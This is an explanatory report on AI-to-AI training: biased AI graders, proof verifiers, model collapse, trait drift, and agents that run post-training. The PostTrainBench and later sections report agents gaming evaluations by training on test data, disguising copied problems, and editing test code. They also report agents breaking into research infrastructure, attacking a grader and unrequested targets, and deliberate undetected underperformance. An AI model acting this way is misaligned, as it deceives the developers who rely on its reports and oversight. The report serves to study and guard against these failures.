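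The bias was weaker when the grader was less closely related to the teacher. Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral models as students and GPT and Gemini models as graders.

| Relationship between teacher and grader | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same family | 2.8% |

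The graders were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers. But a small classifier that the researchers trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently learned recognizable habits from their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to explain roughly half of the bias in that case.

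The bias was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming. Changing the grader's instructions didn't reduce it. In a test against human judgments, adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but the developer must already know how biased the grader is on those examples.

These figures apply to contests between students that had finished training, but a grader used during training could have the same bias, which would reward the student for sounding more like the teacher. V3, for example, helped both write R1's fine-tuning examples and train R1's helpfulness grader. The link is closer still in V4, which grades its own answers during training. Li and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek's models, so the size of any bias there is unknown.

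The same concern applies to outside tests. If DeepSeek's recent models did learn from Claude or GPT-6 Astra, a comparison graded by either one might overrate DeepSeek's models.

A related grader may also share the teacher's factual mistakes. If the teacher adds before it multiplies, a grader that learned arithmetic from the teacher will probably do the same and give the student's wrong answer full marks. In that case, the grader's approval doesn't give the developer an independent second check.

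### Rules and programs

Answer keys and test programs, which DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning problems, avoid this dependence on the teacher. They can still be wrong, usually by rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. For example, a checker may not recognize that "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number. On general science questions, where correct answers vary more in wording, such checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

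Software tests more often err by accepting faulty work. In one reviewed study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs to real software bugs that would still pass the tests, and it found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried. A student model in reinforcement learning also makes many attempts, and it receives a reward whenever one passes, even if the work is faulty.

A formal proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof, but it checks the proof only against the statement someone wrote in its formal language. If that statement leaves out a condition of the original problem, Lean can accept a valid proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

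For an essay or a piece of advice, a program can check the length and format but not whether the content is any good.

### Several unrelated graders

Another remedy is to accept an answer only if several graders approve it. If two graders are each as accurate as the earlier filter and make their mistakes independently, together they will accept 81% of right answers but only 0.25% of wrong ones. On the task where only 1% of answers are right, this raises the share of right answers among those accepted from 15% to about 77%.

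A second grader adds nothing if it always makes the same mistakes as the first. Real graders share some mistakes but not all. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Even models from different companies were trained on much of the same web text, and some may have been trained on each other's answers.

Choosing graders from different model families should still reduce the kind of favoritism that Li and colleagues measured. It won't fix a mistake that all the families share or a rubric that leaves out something important. It also multiplies the cost, which is why Yang, Guo and colleagues used their stronger grader only for occasional tests.

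### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a grader for the grader

DeepSeek tried a more ambitious solution for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained an AI grader called a verifier to find flaws in proofs and score them. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematical experts scored the first set of proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for matching them:

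score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier rewarded for scoring proofs correctly could give a bad proof 0, justify the score with an invented flaw, and still earn the full reward. DeepSeek therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing.

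The meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of this improvement could be the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier scores highly, whether or not they are better.

DeepSeek used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, so DeepSeek also rewarded it for judging them accurately. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from.

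For the last two rounds of training, DeepSeek replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every criticism. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the criticisms, and a score of 1 if it confirmed none. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

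The best evidence for the method comes from experts who graded the final model's best proofs. They found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had each passed 64 checks by the model. An AI grader can evidently be useful for work that answer keys can't grade, if experts check its early training and its final results.

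But the 64 checks all come from one model, so they are not independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of spotting a certain flaw, the flaw would escape all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. A model that cannot identify why a step is wrong, however, may miss the flaw every time, and the automatic process would then label the faulty proof as correct and train the next verifier on it. The verifier and the proof writer also develop from the same model, and in the final version a single model does both jobs.

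The method struggled with the hardest olympiad problems, and it would be harder to use outside mathematics. Experts can usually agree on whether a step in a proof is valid, so the meta-verifier has reliable judgments to learn from, but they agree much less often on whether a criticism of an essay is fair.

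## Do errors build up when each model trains the next?

Errors build up when each model trains only on the output of the one before it, a problem known as model collapse. Successive models lose rare cases first and then most of their variety, while adding mistakes of their own. The errors usually level off when developers keep the original data and add to it, and a model can even improve if something outside it checks the new data. There is much less evidence about gradual changes in a model's values or behavior, which are a different problem.

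### A bell curve that trains its successor

A bell curve is the simplest "model" that can collapse. Suppose the heights of adults in a town average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance of 100). A researcher measures M people and fits a curve to their heights. The curve's center is the average of those heights, and its variance is their average squared distance from the center. The researcher then discards the measurements, draws M made-up heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

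Each fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average, because its center comes from the same heights and so lies closer to them than the true average does. If m is the average of the M heights and μ is the true average, then

sum of (height − m)² = sum of (height − μ)² − M × (m − μ)²

Let σ² be the true variance. The first term on the right is M × σ² on average. The second is σ² on average, because the average of M heights has a variance of σ²/M. The left side is therefore (M − 1) × σ² on average, and dividing by M gives

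expected variance of the fitted curve = (1 − 1/M) × σ²

Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood fit because it is the curve that makes the observed heights most probable. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of samples per generation, so the share left after n generations is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. With 100 samples and 100 generations, about 37% is left (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the standard deviation has fallen from 10 cm to about 6 cm. Even if the center hasn't moved, the share of people taller than 190 cm has fallen from 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,000.

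But the center typically moves about 8 cm over the 100 generations. The 37% is an average over many repetitions, pulled up by a few that stay wide. A typical repetition ends with only about 13% of the original variance.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original, so random ups and downs gradually narrow the curve.

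Larger samples greatly slow this loss of variance. With 10,000 samples, 99% of the variance would remain after 100 generations. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), a developer can slow or prevent collapse by drawing more samples in each generation than in the last, though this takes more and more computation.

Rare cases can disappear much sooner. If one text in 200 contains a certain dialect word, a sample of 100 texts has a 61% chance of not containing it. A model that exactly reproduced a sample without the word would never write it, and no later model in the chain could recover it.

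### The experiment that made model collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model in a July 2024 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text; a value of 34 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens.

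The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on this dataset, used that model to write another, and continued for nine generations. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

Perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points when the researchers kept none of the original text, but performance declined only slightly when they mixed a random 10% of that text into each generation's training data.

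In the best-known example, models continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model wrote a muddled paragraph about churches, and the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some that it would almost never have written. Penalizing repetition made the models even worse.

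The researchers had the models write using beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it leaves out unusual ones in every generation of models.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers add each new batch of synthetic data to the old data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original, and they trained the next model either on that set alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. The table shows the models' loss on stories from the original collection, where lower is better.

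| Model | First model | Fourth model, data replaced | Fourth model, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million parameters) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Every model got worse when new data replaced the old, but improved slightly when the new data was added to the old instead. By the tenth generation, the GPT-2 model whose data was replaced had a loss of 2.91, so its perplexity had roughly tripled. When the models generated more predictable text, the loss reached 9.85.

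The models with added data had up to four times as much training data, which could explain their improvement. To test this, the researchers trained the GPT-2 model on an equally large set written entirely by its predecessor. Its loss still rose, to 2.18, so the amount of data wasn't the main reason. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in this experiment, so the old data helped because it was fixed, not because people had written it.

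The team also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for each model | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 | None |
| Newest synthetic data only, in growing batches | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Original data and every synthetic batch | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

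The bottom row has a limit because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch is only a tenth of the data when it arrives, so its random errors move the model a tenth as far as they otherwise would and add a hundredth as much to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The same thing happens with the bell curve. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024) that if the researcher keeps all the old heights, generation k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(M × k²) instead of 1 − 1/M. With 100 samples per generation, about 98% of the variance is left however long the process runs, even though only 1% of the heights are real measurements by the 100th generation.

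Keeping the old data doesn't preserve everything. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. When they replaced the old data, the models ended up generating the same face repeatedly. Adding to the old data kept the major differences between faces, but details such as glasses no longer seemed to appear.

### Which experiment is closer to real development?

For pre-training, adding data is a much more realistic assumption than replacing it. Existing web data remains available after a model is trained, and training sets have grown. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model, 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

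But a developer may not have the budget to train on all the data. Kazdan and colleagues tested this case by letting the data accumulate but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. These models performed worse than models trained on all the data, but they declined more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and the decline usually leveled off.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions about model collapse depend on unrealistic conditions. They also found eight different definitions of the term in 28 earlier papers. In one case, two research groups disagreed about the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled and then leveled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while the other rejected the label because the error had stopped rising.

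According to *Context Collapse* (2026), other researchers have proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Different definitions also help explain why this seems to contradict the reassuring results. A model can stop improving without getting steadily worse, so its error can still be bounded.

Schaeffer co-wrote all three papers that defend adding data, so they aren't independent. But the main result is a short proof that readers can check, and another group derived the same kind of limit at about the same time.

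Post-training can look more like replacement, because a developer may use its newest model to write a whole new set of examples. DeepSeek did something like this for R1, but with two important differences from the experiments in which models collapsed. The company fine-tuned V3-Base, which had already learned from trillions of tokens of web text and books, and it used answer keys to remove wrong solutions.

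I think Schaeffer and colleagues are right that sudden, general failure is unlikely, and that the loss of rare cases deserves more attention. A model's average score can stay the same while it gets worse at things that rarely appear in its data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that speakers of less common languages and marginalized communities may feel the effects earlier and more severely.

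Some evidence suggests that post-training also changes a model's skills unevenly. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic data and estimated which arithmetic skills it had mastered. The training tended to strengthen skills the model was already good at and weaken those it was bad at.

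### Why models trained on synthetic data can still improve

The bell-curve example had no way to distinguish realistic heights from unrealistic ones. An outside check provides one. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. If it writes 16 answers to each problem, about three will be right, and an answer key can identify them. The next model trains only on those correct answers and will probably solve more than 20% of such problems, even though the earlier model wrote all the training data.

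*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data and sometimes better than the full set of human-written examples. The benefit depends on how many wrong answers the check lets through.

Checking answers for correctness doesn't preserve variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 95% of the time and by another 5% of the time. If both give the right answer, both pass the check, but the rarer method can still disappear by chance as each model trains the next. Accuracy can therefore rise over several generations while the range of solutions shrinks.

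Unverified synthetic data can also help when there is little real data. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on different mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Adding about 1,000 synthetic examples improved the model when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer, but with more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. In that range, a small set of real examples alone could beat a mixture that contained ten times as many real ones.

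### Does a model's behavior drift?

Researchers have to measure drift in behavior separately from loss of variety, because either can happen without the other. A model can, for example, become more flattering or more willing to help with crimes while keeping all its variety.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They then trained each new model on text from the previous one. An AI grader scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's score in the fourth round or later.

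With ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 runs. This growth also depended on small details of the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started from 24 examples but faded when they started from 26. When they repeated one run in which a trait had grown ten times with different random choices, the trait did not grow in any of the repeats. The most "optimistic" model had stopped writing sentences and produced mostly lucky emojis, which a developer would easily notice.

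Traits grew much more reliably with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to give a chosen answer than a rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. A trait could become extreme while the text stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences got shorter.

The main difference was that each round continued from the previous model's weights. When the researchers went back to the original weights before each round, the traits mostly stopped growing. This matters for companies that repeatedly update a model on user feedback, since users may keep rewarding flattery. The experiment shows what constant pressure in one direction can do, but it assumed that users always prefer the latest model's answers and didn't measure how often such pressure occurs.

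*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a model that gradually became misaligned when it repeatedly served as its own teacher, even though the training data was harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 of the model's own safe answers did not have this effect. The researchers warn that tests of general ability may not reveal the change.

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base before it trained R1 on the large set of examples, which should limit this kind of build-up. Its reinforcement learning keeps updating the same weights, but neither experiment tested reinforcement learning with answer keys.

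### Ten generations of owls

Hidden traits can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and had them write lists of numbers. They trained a fresh copy on each teacher's numbers, had it write numbers for the next copy, and continued this for ten generations.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. First-generation students did so in 55.6% of answers, and tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The original Qwen model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers. The researchers measured how far each model's activations had shifted toward the teachers' preference. In the tenth generation, this shift was still 57.5% as large as the teachers'.

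When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the shift in their activations was still there. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls in 18.9% of answers, even without the prompt. A trait that no longer shows up in a test may therefore still be present in the model.

The researchers chose two of the three teachers because those two produced many usable lists, so these chains were not typical. Among eight teachers trained the same way, the share of usable lists ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The trait was also harmless, and every generation started from the same weights. Even so, the trait faded in all three chains.

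### What is measured and what is argued

Commercial models change between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) lists several studies of this. One found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another traced changes in moral values across editions of 14 models. A third tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. None of these studies gives the smallest change its method could detect. They also don't show that training on an earlier model's output caused the changes, because companies change many things between versions.

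The broader claim that models will drift into harmful behavior still rests mostly on argument. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, propose that a well-behaved AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select each one for good behavior, as long as their tests are fixed and unreliable. They don't think this will always happen, and they offer only a little experimental evidence.

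Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* instead emphasizes why new models may resemble older ones. They train on huge numbers of the older models' answers and on what people write online about how AI systems behave. This could preserve faults as well as good values.

The risk of drift depends heavily on whether faults last. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that the developer's tests miss. If nothing removes these faults, there is a 63% chance of at least one after 100 updates. The risk is much lower if faults usually fade, as most traits did when researchers restarted from the same weights. The risk is higher if each update builds on the last and users or graders keep rewarding the fault.

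## What changes when AI agents run the training themselves?

An agent that runs a student model's training has much more control than a model that only supplies examples or grades. It can choose the data, decide how to test the result and write the report that people read. In experiments, agents have cheated at this work many times, and at least once in a way that made the cheating harder to find. There is much less evidence that they sabotage it.

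### What agents do in training

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude and used them for distillation. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says SenseTime also had Claude write the distillation software, then start and monitor the training runs.

Anthropic is in a good position to know this, because an agent that monitors a run through Claude has to send Claude the run's output. But Anthropic doesn't say how large the runs were, whether they worked or how closely SenseTime's staff supervised them.

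Other Chinese companies gave Claude different parts of the job. Alibaba used it to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Z.ai had it write tasks, solutions and tests, so one misunderstanding could end up in all three, as with the general tasks for DeepSeek's V3.2. Z.ai also had it score and filter training data. Xiaomi had it reconstruct programmers' working environments from records of their sessions and write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

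American developers use agents heavily too. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Researchers' use of agents to monitor runs grew sharply between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

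In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) estimated how often agents succeed at different kinds of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In October, agents completed without help 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

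A 79% success rate may be less reassuring than it looks, because a monitor that misses a problem may leave no sign that anything went wrong, whereas broken code usually fails visibly.

The figures also depend partly on an AI grader. For its September estimates, OpenAI used an agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in those estimates needed a person to step in at least once.

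### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench tests the whole job on a small scale. It gives an agent ten hours and one chip to train a small base model for a particular test. Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models with each of seven tests, so each agent had 28 tasks. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.

In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their own developers had post-trained. The gain over the base models is less impressive than it seems, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. When the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, the base models scored 18.1% without any training.

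Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Gemma model to score 89% on tool use, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent only had to prepare its model for this test, while Google had trained its version for many purposes. In several other runs, the same agent cheated by training on the test's questions. Runs in which the AI judge caught cheating received the base model's score, so the judge presumably found nothing wrong in the run that scored 89%.

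By November, agents had become much better. *TrainExplorer* gives these results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Official version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 26.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 49.2% | 13.6% | 37.2% | 28.5% |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 84.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
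| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 33.3% | 30.5% | 27.7% | 16.1% |
| Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 82.2% | 75.0% | 51.5% | 76.4% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 29.6% | 27.5% | 32.6% | 34.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.1% | 56.1% | 29.0% | 58.9% |
| Weighted average | 44.8% | 36.5% | 30.8% | 30.3% |

The base model averaged 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. In March, the best agent had closed about 36%, but the comparison is rough because the March figure is an average over four base models.

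The agents in the March study relied almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning. Only agents based on Claude used reinforcement learning, applying GRPO after fine-tuning, as DeepSeek did for R1.

### Choosing the data, the test and the report

When a model only writes training examples, the developer can still evaluate the student model with a test that the teacher model had no part in. An agent that runs the whole training process may be able to influence that test too.

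The simplest way for an agent to game a test is through the training data. In one PostTrainBench run, an agent based on Kimi K2.5 read the files for the health test, worked out its themes and marking criteria, and wrote training examples to match. Someone who looked through those examples would see ordinary medical questions and no sign that the agent had written them around the test.

An agent can also change the test itself. In an early trial of PostTrainBench that used simpler instructions, OpenAI's Codex agent edited the testing software to raise its own scores.

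A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose an agent trains ten versions of a model, and each would solve 20% of competition problems in the long run. The agent tests every version once on a 30-question exam and reports the best score. If the results are independent, the best score will average about 32% by luck. On a new exam, the chosen version would average about 20%.

Human researchers make this mistake too, but an agent can make it on a much larger scale because it can train and test more versions than anyone has time to read about. The developer needs to know both how many versions the agent tried and how well the best one did.

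### Honest mistakes

Some of the cheating in PostTrainBench looks more like carelessness. The questions for the tool-use test are published online in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used that section as training data, with three of the four base models. Rank and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but they also say the agent failed to recognize what the data was.

In another run, the same agent noted after about two and a half hours that the rules did not allow it to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Several hours and many failed attempts later, it did so. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see. That would be similar to a person forgetting an instruction by mistake, but the developer would still have a student model trained on forbidden data.

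### Reward hacking

Other cases are hard to explain as mistakes. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times in the training data. A comment in its script described the purpose as overfitting to the test. Kimi K2.5 copied programming problems from a test and labelled them "synthetic examples".

Opus 4.6 went further in one run. It copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, but left the logic, instructions and test cases unchanged. Rank and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to obscure the copying. A filter that searched for the original names could easily have missed the copied problems.

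When the researchers had an AI judge audit a group of newer agents, it flagged training on test material 23 times, across five agents. Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. Since it was also the best agent, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well, at 21.6%, and the judge didn't flag any of its runs. The judge may also have missed some cheating, particularly by agents that were good at hiding it.

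In a similar case with more serious consequences, OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after what it calls the Hugging Face incident. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes the Anthropic chief executive's account, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored them.

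An attack on a grader fits reward hacking better than sabotage, because the grader produced the score. But an agent that can break into a training system could also change the data or logs stored there, whether or not it wanted to harm the student.

### Deliberate sabotage

In the PostTrainBench cases, the agents were trying to raise the student's score, even when their methods taught it very little. None of these cases were sabotage, which would mean that an agent deliberately made a student worse or gave it a trait the developer didn't want.

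The best evidence for sabotage shows that models are capable of it. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues, which found that models can deliberately underperform in machine-learning experiments without being caught by AI monitors that had no examples of such behavior to learn from. We can't infer from this how often an agent would do so in ordinary work.

Low scores alone wouldn't reveal sabotage, because agents still fail at much of this work for ordinary reasons. If an agent fails at 65% of long research tasks, a few deliberate failures would be very hard to pick out. A hidden trait, like the students' preference for owls, would be even harder to find.

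A developer's response should depend on whether the agent was trying to spoil the work. A clearer label on the test data might have prevented the tool-use mistakes, and a new test that the agent has never seen would expose a student that had only memorized the old one. Neither would necessarily stop sabotage, because the agent could train a student that passes the test but behaves badly elsewhere.

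### How cheating could pass from agent to agent

A growing number of researchers at OpenAI run four or more agents at once. If agents work on the same project, an agent that sees another get a good score by cheating might copy the trick. Unlike the hidden transfer of traits, this wouldn't require shared starting weights or any training, and a person who read the same messages could see it too.

Training could also pass cheating from one agent to the next. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* describes a way to collect records of agents doing post-training so that a base model can learn the skill from them. If those records include undetected cheating, the next agent may learn to cheat too. Filtering the records by score would work poorly, because successful cheating gets a high score.

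### Faster research and weaker understanding

OpenAI argues that automated research could lower the cost of advanced AI and help solve safety problems, because an agent that can do AI research can also do safety research. Its researchers have each been running more experiments, with a record number in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than before. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI says that humans are "still central" to AI development.

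Agents can also leave better records than people do. An agent's log may contain every command it ran, and human researchers rarely write down that much. Some of the cheating in PostTrainBench was easy to confirm because the agents had described it in their own scripts. Developers can build record-keeping into the training process. AutoTrainess, for example, requires an agent to follow separate steps for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging.

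But a log is useful only if someone reads it. At OpenAI's August rate, a person following everything the agents did would have about three days of agent work to review for every day of human work. A developer will probably have another AI system do most of that reading, as Rank and colleagues did.

People may also lose some of the knowledge they need to judge what they read. OpenAI reports that its researchers now ask each other for less technical help, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions as a result. OpenAI presents this as a saving, and it is one, but it also means researchers have fewer occasions to explain to each other how the training works. It is not known whether this has made them worse at catching mistakes.

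Some of this concern comes from within the AI companies. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

There is also disagreement about how close this is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's data on real work with forecasts based on benchmarks. The tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long in the benchmark-based estimates as in OpenAI's data. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, though the success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

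### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for American legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

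Under this proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future leading models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to allow ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, but prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

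Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. During that time, it won't use a new leading model for research aimed at improving later models' capabilities.

The wait would give people time to look for faults before a new model writes training data for its successor or grades it. How much this helps depends on the tests. Two months should be enough to find a model that often cheats, but a trait that appears only under an unusual prompt could go unnoticed for much longer.

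Most of the objections are that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and thinks companies should stop altogether. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

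The delay is small because research continues with the previous model. If a new model would make research g times as fast, then a wait of w days costs

delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. Waiting 60 days to use a new model then delays research by only 20 days, because in that time researchers can use the old model to do work that would take 40 days with the new one. Over six generations of models, the delays would add up to 120 days.

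OpenAI's experience suggests that companies do switch models in this way. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, it gave Astra-class models 59.2% less computing power for reinforcement learning, but increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports a wait but wants a longer one. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if the rule applied to every small improvement in a model. If it applied only to "significantly" better models, a company might avoid some of the waits by improving its models in smaller steps. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

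Both estimates use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent. Naam thinks real-world data contradicts that group's forecasts, among others. The exact number of days depends on the forecasts, but the argument about using the previous model doesn't.

Gould and Bostock also point out that the wait would not provide the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped to gain. But Amodei doesn't rely on the wait alone, because he treats pacing the frontier as a separate principle from the speed limit.

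Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause was "literally impossible" and that he doubted Anthropic's call for one was genuine. He was responding to an earlier Anthropic proposal, not to the much more modest 60-to-90-day wait.

An American law would also have little power over Chinese developers. If Anthropic sold a new model to the public during the waiting period, a company such as MiniMax could start training on the model's answers before Anthropic was allowed to.

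## Can anyone check how a finished model was trained?

Tests on a finished model can sometimes identify its teacher, but they can't reconstruct how the developer trained it. A developer can make this much easier to check by keeping a sealed record during training, though researchers have tried this only on fairly small models. Even an accurate record wouldn't show that the teacher's answers were sound or that the student has no hidden traits.

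### What can a model's name and style show?

The easiest test is to ask a model what it is. V3 sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that it was trained directly on ChatGPT's answers. Suppose 80% of models trained that way would make this mistake, as would 40% of models that only picked up the name from web pages. An investigator who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of direct training at 67%.

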